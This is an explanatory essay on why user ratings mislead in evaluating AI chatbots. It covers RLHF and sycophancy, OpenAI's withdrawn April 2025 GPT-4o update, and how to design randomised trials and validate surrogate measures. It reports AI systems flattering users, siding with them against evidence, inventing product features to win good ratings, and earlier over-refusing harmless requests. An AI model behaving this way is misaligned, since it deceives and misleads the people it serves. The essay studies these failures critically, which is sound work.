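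Comparisons between the randomly assigned groups should be safer, but adjusting for time spent chatting weakens them. Among people who chatted for the same amount of time, those who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. But the voices led people to chat for longer, about 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with 4.4 minutes of typing. Someone who talks to the expressive voice for only four minutes a day may be less drawn to chatbots than someone who types for four minutes. Matching people on time therefore compares different kinds of people and partly undoes the random assignment.

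After the same adjustment, people who discussed a set personal topic each day were slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. An evaluator who measured only one of these outcomes would have reported either a benefit or a harm, but not both.

The average participant chatted for about five minutes a day, roughly what the researchers had asked for. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed over three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. A trial of ordinary users may include too few of these users to show what happens to them.

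Researchers could recruit heavy users and pay a random half of them to stop for a month. Economists did this with Facebook in 2018, and the people who gave it up reported slightly higher wellbeing than those who kept using it.

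## What happens when user ratings decide which AI is built

Companies also use ratings to decide how the next version of an assistant will behave. Errors in the ratings then affect everyone who uses that version, including people who never rate anything.

### How a thumbs-up reaches the next model

Developers commonly train assistants on *preference comparisons*, in which people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. From many such choices, developers build a *reward model*, a program that can score any answer. In the usual version, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

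P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores a point higher, it has a 73% chance. The developers then train the assistant to give higher-scoring answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The scores can also come from ordinary users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot users would mark with a heart emoji. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, but the reward model learned to predict them well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

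The researchers then trained three versions that differed only in how much weight they gave to hearts. In a live test, a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%. The replies became more positive and bubbly, but they scored lower for helpfulness and safety on reward models trained on experts' judgements. When the researchers optimised too strongly for hearts, the chatbot kept adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often give a heart when they end a conversation.

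Before releasing a new version, companies also run A/B tests, in which they give it to a random group of users and compare that group with people who still have the old one. These are randomised trials, so they show what the new version causes, but they usually measure ratings or use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven-day tests of Meta's social chatbots, in which seven of eight new versions raised engagement. The largest rise was 19.4%, on a measure of how much active users did. A week of heavier use could mean that people were getting more out of the chatbot, or only that they found it harder to stop.

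### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changing how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and reported no test that separated the changes, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

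Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the update.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. A larger A/B test with the same measures would probably not have prevented the mistake, because the users in the test did like the update and adding more users would only have made OpenAI surer of that.

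### What choosing by rating does to the gain

Simple algebra shows when choosing the better-rated assistant also means choosing the more helpful one. Suppose a company has many candidate versions of its assistant, and write each version's average rating as

R = G + B + noise

G is the real gain to users, B is whatever pleases them without helping, such as flattery, and the noise comes from accidents such as who happened to give a rating. All three are in rating points. If we plot G against R and draw the best straight line through the candidates, the slope of the line is the gain we should expect from each extra point of rating:

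slope = Cov(G, R) / Var(R)

Var(R), the variance, is the square of the standard deviation of R. Cov(G, R), the covariance, is positive if versions with higher ratings tend to help more and negative if they tend to help less. If the noise is unrelated to the other two parts, then

Cov(G, R) = Var(G) + Cov(G, B)

Var(R) = Var(G) + Var(B) + Var(noise) + 2 Cov(G, B)

Suppose first that G, B and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1. The slope is then 1/3, so a version rated one point higher is a third of a point more helpful on average. Choosing by rating still works, but the ratings exaggerate the difference in helpfulness.

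Now suppose the versions that please most tend to help least. Let the standard deviations of G, B and the noise be 1, 2 and 1, and let the correlation between G and B be −0.7. The covariance of G and B is then −0.7 × 1 × 2 = −1.4, so Cov(G, R) = 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 and Var(R) = 1 + 4 + 1 − 2.8 = 3.2. The slope is −0.4/3.2 = −0.125, so choosing the better-rated version lowers the expected gain.

The table shows what happens if the company picks the best of ten candidates, assuming all the quantities follow bell curves. Gains are relative to the average candidate, in standard deviations of G.

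| How the company picks from ten candidates | G and B independent | G and B correlated at −0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rating | +0.89 | −0.34 |
| Highest rating, with all noise removed | +1.09 | −0.41 |
| Highest real gain | +1.54 | +1.54 |

Collecting more ratings reduces the noise. This helps in the first case but does harm in the second, because the company gets better at finding the version that pleases users without helping them.

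The slope is negative only when the correlation between G and B is below −SD(G)/SD(B), which is −0.5 in the second example. If candidates differ at least as much in how much they help as in how much they please users, choosing by rating can't lower the expected gain. The risk is therefore greatest when a company compares versions that are about equally competent but differ a lot in tone.

These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real assistant. The calculation assumes a linear relationship, which is exactly true if all three parts follow a joint normal distribution. It also assumes that the new version comes from the same population as the versions used to estimate the slope. Intensive training can break the second assumption. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on user traffic, and it scored one of their new versions above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons. That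 was a higher rate than for any successful version, yet active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The training had apparently steered the new version toward replies that the reward model overrated. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

### How training magnifies agreement

A company that trains on ratings changes the assistant itself instead of choosing among finished ones. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that a covariance determines the direction of the change here too. In the idealised form of RLHF they study, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The number β measures how hard the developers push for reward.

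Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model would agree with it in 20% of its replies. If agreeing scores one point higher than correcting the user and β is 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e ≈ 2.72, which raises its share of replies from 20% to about 40%. With β at 2, the share rises to 65%. If the model would have agreed only 1% of the time, the share rises to just 2.7% when β is 1, so a model that already corrects the belief reliably is better protected.

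Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several new replies to each of these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common as the number of replies grew. On the other questions, the same procedure made the model more truthful. Training on preferences can therefore make a model more accurate overall but more sycophantic where people's preferences lean towards agreement.

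### People preferred the AI that took their side

Reward models can favour agreement because people do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by measuring how often AI models side with their users. They gave 11 models more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour, and the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

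Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such replies. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that did one or the other. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves as more in the right than the others did, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the AI's replies as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The effects on people's judgements of themselves were larger in the imagined disputes.

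Some participants called the sycophantic AI "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People rated the replies lower when they thought an AI had written them, but those replies influenced them just as much. So a low rating doesn't show that the user has discounted the advice.

These results are close to the worrying case in the algebra, in which pleasing users and helping them conflict, but they don't fully establish it. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who got sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others, but a letter written in an experiment doesn't show that anyone repaired a friendship. Being less willing to apologise is also not always a loss. Forum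 readers had agreed that the person was wrong in the imagined disputes, but nobody knew who was wrong in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to stand firm.

Cheng and colleagues also didn't include a neutral AI in the comparison, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The difference could therefore come partly from criticism making people more apologetic. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which did include a neutral AI, users of the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with other people.

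In the letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, also published in *Science*, Meng accepts that the experiments show a causal effect but questions the study's methods and interpretation, including which people AI should be compared with. Strangers on a forum may judge more harshly than a friend, and people expect different things from an editor and an adviser. In their response, Cheng and colleagues agree that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same AI in several roles. This weakens the claim that models agree 49% too often. It matters less for the experiments, which compared two kinds of AI reply with each other.

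### Approval before and after regret

Real conversations show a similar pattern of approval. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their values. In one typical pattern, people asked "what should I say?" and appeared to send the AI's romantic messages word for word. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in those about relationships and lifestyle.

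The approval figures come from a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. The pattern held across all subjects, so it can't be explained by people giving more thumbs-up ratings when they talk about relationships.

When there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't their own, the share of thumbs-up ratings fell well below average. Some of these users had sent a message drafted by the AI and then written things like "it wasn't me". But when there were signs that users had come to believe something false, approval stayed above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

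The low ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the classifiers often recognised harm by the user's regret, and users who regret what they did would be expected to give low ratings. The classifiers would miss someone who regretted a message a week later and never mentioned it to Claude. Most users don't rate their conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Still, the results suggest that late ratings can reflect harms that users notice, but won't reflect those they don't.

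Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would share users' preferences. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the AI to take over a user's judgement and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the highest-scoring replies neither increased nor reduced the share that took over the user's judgement. Anthropic's training had apparently removed much of the bias towards such replies found in raw user ratings, but it did not steer the assistant towards leaving the judgement to the user.

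### Rating the advice after seeing what it led to

If users rate advice too early, developers could ask for their ratings later. But that is slow and expensive, and it means letting people suffer the consequences of bad advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating those consequences instead.

In one experiment, shopping chatbots could see every product's features, while simulated customers had to ask about them before deciding what to buy. In ordinary training, another AI, standing in for human raters, rated the conversation right after the customer's decision. In the hindsight version, the AI rater first learned whether the product met the customer's needs. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to claim features that the products lacked, because pleasing the customer led to good ratings. When a customer needed a television with 8K resolution and none on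 offer had it, the chatbot trained with hindsight said so.

Two hundred people then tried one chatbot or the other. Each received a requirement, decided whether to buy, rated the service, learned how the purchase had turned out, and rated the service again. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable option.

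| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have seen no reason to prefer one chatbot over another. Among users of the first chatbot, immediate ratings were also not significantly related to how good their purchases were.

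The method works well here because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Simulating how a sister will react to an angry message would be much less reliable. Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator is still safer than a user's prediction, because the chatbot can't inflate the simulator's predictions. But the simulator's errors might still favour bad advice. If it usually predicts that sisters forgive each other, it will reward chatbots for recommending angry messages.

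A later paper, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), gets hindsight from real use by treating a user's next message as evidence about the previous reply. If someone asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph and complains, developers can check which words in the reply become less likely once the model has seen the complaint, and train the model away from them. This could catch ignored instructions and obvious mistakes, but it could miss cases like that of the woman who quarrelled with her sister, because she would probably have thanked the chatbot.

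*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods, so developers can reward some and penalise others. That makes it easier to notice when a chatbot wins immediate approval but does worse later. But developers still have to decide which behaviour is a good sign. People may come back because the assistant helped or because they depend on it, and stopping isn't always a bad sign. Many women in the Mexican trial of a mental health app stopped using it and kept much of the benefit.

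### Other judges and penalties for agreement

Developers can also have someone other than the user rate the replies. A user whose question rests on a mistaken assumption may prefer an answer that repeats it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that training will produce more sycophancy when the same person writes the request and rates the reply, as with every thumbs-up in a chatbot. An outside rater has no stake in the sisters' quarrel, but has even less information about it than the chatbot.

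Independent judges also help little if they are asked the wrong question. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on trained annotators, but asked them which reply was more engaging. An expert asked which reply is more likely to be correct, or which leaves out the other person's point of view, can apply a standard that users might overlook.

AI judges are cheaper than experts but have their own weaknesses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports an experiment on written scoring rules for AI judges. When the rules described support or courtesy as validating users and avoiding conflict, training on the judges' scores could make the model more agreeable. Replacing users with an AI judge therefore doesn't remove sycophancy if the judge's instructions reward it.

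A more direct remedy is to subtract points for agreeing with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the earlier example, where agreement earned one extra point, that penalty is one point, and it brings agreement from 40% back to 20%. Their result is theoretical, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

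Developers can apply this penalty only if they can detect agreement and know that the user's belief is false. They can do both when a user gets a capital city wrong, but they can't easily do so when a user says "my sister has always been selfish". Penalizing all agreement would teach the assistant to contradict users who are right.

### What companies say they do

After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to treating behaviour problems as possible reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good, which it had failed to do with the withdrawn version. It planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some versions early.

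In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should catch advice people come to regret. But long-term satisfaction still only reflects whether people feel helped, and former members of the Cambridge-Somerville programme were grateful for the programme 30 years later.

Nie and colleagues describe a more cautious use of reactions at Meta. They found reactions too noisy to be the main reward, and used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the chat only to help select training examples. They still judged each new version by engagement. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic write that the industry trains models on both human feedback, which remains central, and examples that developers generate from written principles.

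These are the companies' own descriptions, and OpenAI's date from spring 2025, so current practice may differ. None reports a trial of whether users of the released version ended up better off.

### What ratings are good for

Ratings have advantages. They cost almost nothing and come from people with real problems, whereas a trial with a control group may take months and cover a single use. They also give users a say. Han and colleagues point out that expert annotators may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. A developer who overrides users for their own good can also be wrong. Someone who wants comfort after a quarrel may already know that it isn't advice.

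Users also notice many real failures. False refusals, in which Meta's chatbot declined a harmless request, fell from over 20% to under 5% on user traffic during development. Nie and colleagues also used failures in live conversations to correct a model that often answered Hindi speakers in English. OpenAI was watching user feedback, among other signals, in the two days before it decided to withdraw the GPT-4o update.

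Written complaints can be more useful than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints from real conversations and kept those that should apply to anyone asking the same question. They then had two AI models revise the criticised replies, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53% of cases with the complaint and 26% without it.

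An AI judge often missed these improvements. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A company that relied on this judge instead of its users would have discarded many real corrections.

The exact rates are uncertain because another AI judged whether each problem had been fixed, and on real conversations it agreed with human checkers only modestly more than chance. A second test gives firmer evidence. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good replies, so they knew what needed fixing. Feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%.

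A developer can check a complaint such as "this command deletes every account, not just the inactive ones", but a thumbs-up on advice about a quarrel gives them nothing similar to check. Companies can therefore act on specific complaints and wait to choose releases by overall approval until they have tested whether approval predicts the improvement they care about.

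## Designing an evaluation that separates the two

Suppose a company has built an assistant for people deciding whether to change jobs. Users describe their work, savings and prospects, and the assistant helps them compare leaving with staying. They rate it highly, and the company wants to know whether using it makes them better off.

### The claim, the outcome and the date

"Our assistant helps people make better career decisions" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that, among employed adults in Britain who are thinking of leaving their job, a 30-minute session with the assistant raises satisfaction with working life six months later by at least 4 points out of 100, compared with 30 minutes of web search.

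The company can't use job changes to measure success, because some users should stay in their jobs. It should measure satisfaction with working life, which applies whether people leave or stay. It should also record outcomes that depend less on mood, such as pay and whether the person is in work. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) followed refugees' employment in Switzerland for three years, with 1,025 cases in each group, so its main result did not depend on whether anyone liked the AI.

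The date matters because the benefits of a good change can take time to appear. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) describes a website where people struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job, could toss a virtual coin for advice. On major decisions, about 56% followed the coin, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. After two months, people who had made a major change were about a point happier on a ten-point scale than people who had not. But comparing people by their coin toss result gave no clear evidence that the change had made them happier. The same comparison did give clear evidence after six months, so a two-month trial of the assistant could miss a real benefit.

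Levitt could not randomly assign people to quit, so he used a coin toss to randomize the advice they received. The company would similarly randomize access to its assistant. This would test whether the assistant's advice helps people, not whether quitting does.

### Four groups

The company randomly assigns people to use the assistant, chat with the same AI about a hobby, search the web about their job decision, or do no assigned activity. Each activity lasts 30 minutes. People in the last group only fill in the questionnaires and can otherwise do what they normally would, including asking another chatbot. The company should later ask everyone what other help they used.

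| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Assistant and nothing | The whole effect of the session, including attention, hope and time spent thinking about work |
| Assistant and hobby chat | What discussing the job adds to a chat with an AI |
| Assistant and web search | What the assistant adds to the same time spent on the same question with a familiar tool |
| Hobby chat and nothing | The effect of any chat with this AI |

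None of these comparisons fully removes the effect of expecting more from the assistant. That would take a balanced placebo design, which is hard to arrange with a chatbot. The hobby chat can also start giving advice. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, the hobby chatbot made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, although its only instruction was to stay on topic. The company should check that its hobby chats do not turn into career advice.

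With money for a fifth group, the company could give people the assistant's questions as a plain form. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examines a trial that did this. Young adults spent four days on career exercises, either with an AI agent or by answering nearly identical questions in writing. Daily surveys suggested that both formats worked, so a study of the agent's users alone would have looked encouraging. But in the larger of the trial's two samples, those users ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than people who used the form, though doubt can be healthy. A form costs almost nothing to run, so an agent is worth building only if it does better than a form.

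The agent's designers had told it not to be overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions, but the conversations showed that it praised people in 52% of its messages and challenged them in about 1%. The more often it pressed people to decide, the more doubt they reported at the end, though it may have pressed people more when they were already unsure. An evaluator who doesn't read a sample of conversations could wrongly blame the design for poor results when the agent hadn't followed it.

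### What to ask, and who should score it

Before assigning anyone to a group, the company asks everyone to rate their current satisfaction, how likely they are to change jobs, and what score they expect in six months with and without the assistant. These forecasts are worth comparing with what happens, because even confident ones can be wrong. In Levitt's experiment, fewer than half of the people who were certain they would make a change had made it two months later if the coin toss came up against it.

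Right after the session, people in the first three groups rate it from 1 to 5. Six months later, everyone reports their satisfaction with working life before the questionnaire mentions the session. The company then asks those who had the assistant, "What do you think your score would be today if you had never used it?" Subtracting that answer from their actual score gives felt benefit in points, the same unit as the measured gain. People who had the hobby chat or web search answer the same question about their session.

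Knowing which group they are in can still bias people's reported satisfaction. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review of medical trials in which patients who knew their treatment exaggerated its benefit by 0.56 standard deviations, compared with patients who did not know. If satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a bias of that size is about 11 points, nearly three times the gain the company hopes to find. A conversation about careers may not produce a bias that large, but the company can reduce the risk by describing the study as a comparison of several ways to think about work, without saying which one it sells.

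It can also use an outcome that other people score. A week after the session, participants write down, without AI, what they have decided and why. Career counsellors then mark whether each person considered the main costs, risks and alternatives. The counsellors should not know who used what, so someone first removes remarks such as "the chatbot pointed out". *The impact of blinding on trial results* found only one study that compared scorers who knew the groups with scorers who did not, using a subjective scale. Those who knew reported benefits 0.2 standard deviations larger. That bias would be as large as the company's target.

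### Following up everyone

The company has to follow up with everyone it assigned, including people who closed the chat after two minutes. Suppose the people who reply report an average satisfaction of 60 in both the assistant group and the group that got nothing. If everyone in the assistant group replies but a fifth of the other group does not, and the missing people would have averaged 70, that group's true average is 62. The assistant would seem to have had no effect when it had actually lowered satisfaction by 2 points.

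Levitt had 22,511 usable coin tosses and received 13,935 completed surveys after two months and 8,159 after six. About 30% of participants had named a friend or relative whom he could also ask. Judging by those people's answers at two months, 86% of participants who had followed the coin completed the survey, against 80% of those who had not. The company could also ask each person at the start to name someone who could later confirm whether they had changed jobs, and it could pay more for the follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues, who lost few participants, paid at least £12 an hour for the first session and £18 for the second.

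Before recruiting anyone, the company preregisters the main outcome, when it will be measured, the main comparison (here, the assistant against web search) and how it will handle missing answers.

### How many people it takes

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, offers a rule for the number of people in each group:

n ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the smallest gain worth detecting, in standard deviations. If the true gain is d, a study with that many people has an 80% chance (its *power*) of producing a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level.

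The 16 comes from the typical chance error, or *standard error*, in the difference between the two groups' averages. With n people in each group, this error is √(2/n) standard deviations. A result has to be about 2 standard errors from zero to be significant. For 80% of results to be significant, the true gain, d, has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or about 2.84 in total. So d = 2.84 × √(2/n), which gives n = 2 × 2.84²/d², or about 16/d².

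| Smallest gain to detect | In points, if the standard deviation is 20 | People per group | Four groups | To recruit, if a fifth drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 178 | 712 | 890 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 8,000 |

Halving the gain a study is meant to detect quadruples the number of people it needs. For 90% power, the 16 in the sample-size formula becomes 21, so detecting a gain of 0.2 takes 525 people per group.

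The company should base d on the average gain across everyone it assigns, including people who ignore the advice. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 65% of people who discussed careers said they had followed the AI's advice. If acting on the advice adds 0.3 standard deviations and only two-thirds of people act on it, the average gain is 0.2, and the company needs 400 people per group instead of the 178 it would need if everyone did.

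Adjusting for starting scores can reduce the number of people needed. If starting and final scores have a correlation of r, the adjustment multiplies that number by 1 − r², so an r of 0.6 reduces 400 to 256. Finding out who benefits takes many more people. To detect a difference of 0.2 between the gains of two equal halves of the sample, such as people under and over 40, the company would need about 1,600 per group.

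### Reading the results

Suppose the company tests two versions of its assistant in the same trial, so there are five groups. In each group, 400 people complete the trial. Version A is warm and supports whatever the user is leaning towards. Version B makes users list what they would give up and asks how they would cope if the new job went badly. These results are invented.

| Average result | Version A | Version B | Hobby chat | Web search | Nothing |
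|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after the session (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.6 | not asked |
| Satisfaction at the start (0 to 100) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Satisfaction after six months | 58.2 | 63.0 | 58.0 | 59.0 | 58.0 |
| Own estimate of the score without the session | 50.2 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 57.0 | not asked |
| Felt benefit | 8.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | not asked |
| Measured gain over nothing | 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | |
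| Perception gap | +7.8 | −4.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | |

Users of version A improved by 8.2 points and gave the assistant credit for 8 of them. But people who got nothing also improved by 8 points, probably because people tend to join such a study when work is going badly. With 400 people per group, each difference between groups has a 95% interval of about 2.8 points either way, which puts the gain from version A between −2.6 and 3.0. This is good evidence against the 4-point gain the company hoped for, though it can't prove that the gain is exactly zero. Users rated the hobby chat almost as highly as version A, which suggests that the ratings mostly reflect what it is like to chat with this AI.

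By contrast, users of version B thought it had added one point when it had added five (2.2 to 7.8). They also ended 4 points above the web search group (1.2 to 6.8), the comparison the company had preregistered. The result meets the target, though the true advantage could be much smaller. Enthusiasm is unlikely to explain this advantage, because users of version A were far more enthusiastic and gained almost nothing. The counsellors' marks would be a further check, since they don't depend on how users feel about the assistant.

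A company that went by ratings would release version A. It would make the same choice even if it asked users to estimate their gain in points.

### When a cheap rating can replace the outcome

The company can't wait six months every time it changes its assistant, so it may want a *surrogate measure*, a quick, cheap measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. Medicine has long used these. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives the example of blood pressure. Lowering blood pressure does nothing for a patient's daily life, but it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so makers of blood pressure drugs only have to show that their drug lowers blood pressure.

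The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the classic case of a surrogate that failed. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The trial admitted only patients whose irregular beats had already been suppressed by a drug, then randomly gave them that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 assigned to a matching placebo. According to DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, doctors had been prescribing drugs of this class to hundreds of thousands of patients a year.

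In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Once we know a person's score on the surrogate, knowing which treatment they had should not help us predict their outcome. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, as *Informed decision-making*, a review of these methods, explains. Under Prentice's criterion, people who give the career assistant four stars should do equally well on average, whichever version they used.

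Ratings can fail this test even when happier users do better. Suppose that, within each version, every extra star goes with 5 more points of satisfaction. A four-star user of version A would then average 55.2, and a four-star user of version B would average 66. In either version alone, ratings would seem to predict outcomes very well, yet the version with the higher ratings has the worse outcomes. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that this can happen even if the correlation within each group is perfect. One of its examples is a hormone treatment for women after menopause that lowered cholesterol but increased heart disease.

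### Testing a rating across many versions

To validate its ratings, the company needs to compare versions as well as users. It could randomly assign users to 12 versions, collect ratings from everyone, and follow up a random tenth of them for six months. It would then check whether users of higher-rated versions had better outcomes. Even with thousands of users, this gives only 12 data points, one per version. A correlation of 0.6 across versions would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.87. By contrast, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* cites a validation of blood pressure as a surrogate that used 123 trials with 613,815 participants.

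Chance can also make ratings seem to predict outcomes better than they do. If more cheerful people happen to get version 7, its ratings and outcomes both rise, even though the version caused neither increase. The company can avoid this by randomly splitting each version's follow-up group in two and taking ratings from one half and outcomes from the other.

In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) used this method on 262 past experiments to test 69 quick measures as possible substitutes for a slower one. When data from the same customers was used both to make a decision and to estimate its benefit, the apparent benefit of the usual way of choosing a measure more than doubled. A few experiments also influenced the results so heavily that, for a typical measure, the 262 were equivalent to only about ten.

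Agreement across users may still be a useful clue. Provenzano found that measures closely related to the slow outcome across customers also tended to agree with it across experiments, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Other researchers had worried that the two kinds of agreement could differ. For example, clickbait might raise clicks but lower purchases, even though customers who click more usually buy more. The result comes from online retail, so it doesn't show what happens with chatbots, where a version can raise its rating by flattering people. But the company could reasonably use agreement across users to decide which quick measures to validate first.

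A rating that passes can help compare similar versions for similar users. *proxymate* (2026) describes a framework that checks and corrects such measures and supports about 7,500 online experiments a year. The company should still run a full trial before a major release and whenever a version works in a new way. DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate validated for one drug may fail for another, even one in the same class.

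Training a model on the ratings is one such change. If versions rated 0.1 stars higher used to gain half a point more satisfaction, the company might expect a new version rated 0.6 stars higher to gain 3 points. But if the company trained that version to earn high ratings, it may have learned to earn them in ways that don't help users, and the old relationship no longer applies. The relationship can even reverse, as the selection calculation for user ratings showed. The company therefore has to repeat the six-month follow-up after each round of this training. It should also keep the follow-up answers out of the training data, or they could no longer serve as an independent check.

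### If a trial is out of reach

Teams without the time or money for a full trial can still do better than a star rating. The options below are for an assistant that advises on job changes, listed from most to least informative.

| Measure | What it improves | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Give access in random order, and compare early users with people still waiting | Accounts for natural recovery and regression to the mean | Expectation, attention and any effect of waiting |
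| Have an expert check a random sample of the assistant's claims | Catches false advice that users liked | Whether people acted on it, or would have done as well without it |
| Ask users again weeks later, including those who stopped | Catches regret and fading enthusiasm | Natural recovery, misplaced credit and harm that users never notice |
| Ask for an explanation before the rating | Makes people notice some gaps in their understanding | Gaps they don't notice, and everything that would have happened anyway |

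For a tutor, asking for an explanation would rank higher, especially if someone marks it.

Staggered access suits a company that can't serve everyone on the first day, as long as the order is random. *Putting AI into career coaching* (2026) reports that a career-coaching chatbot reduced negative feelings compared with a waiting list, in a trial of 82 people. By Lehr's rule, a trial with two groups of 41 has at least an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain is 0.62 standard deviations or more, so a null result from a small trial is weak evidence that a tool doesn't help.

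Checking claims takes little effort when the facts are easy to look up, such as notice periods or the qualifications a job requires. But if an expert finds no serious errors in 200 randomly chosen conversations, the share of all conversations with a serious error could still be as high as about 1.5%.

Combining these measures can also make them more useful. A team that staggers access and asks both groups for an explanation can compare the explanations as well as the ratings. Collecting two kinds of self-report only from users is less useful because there is still no comparison group.

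### Withholding a tool that people want

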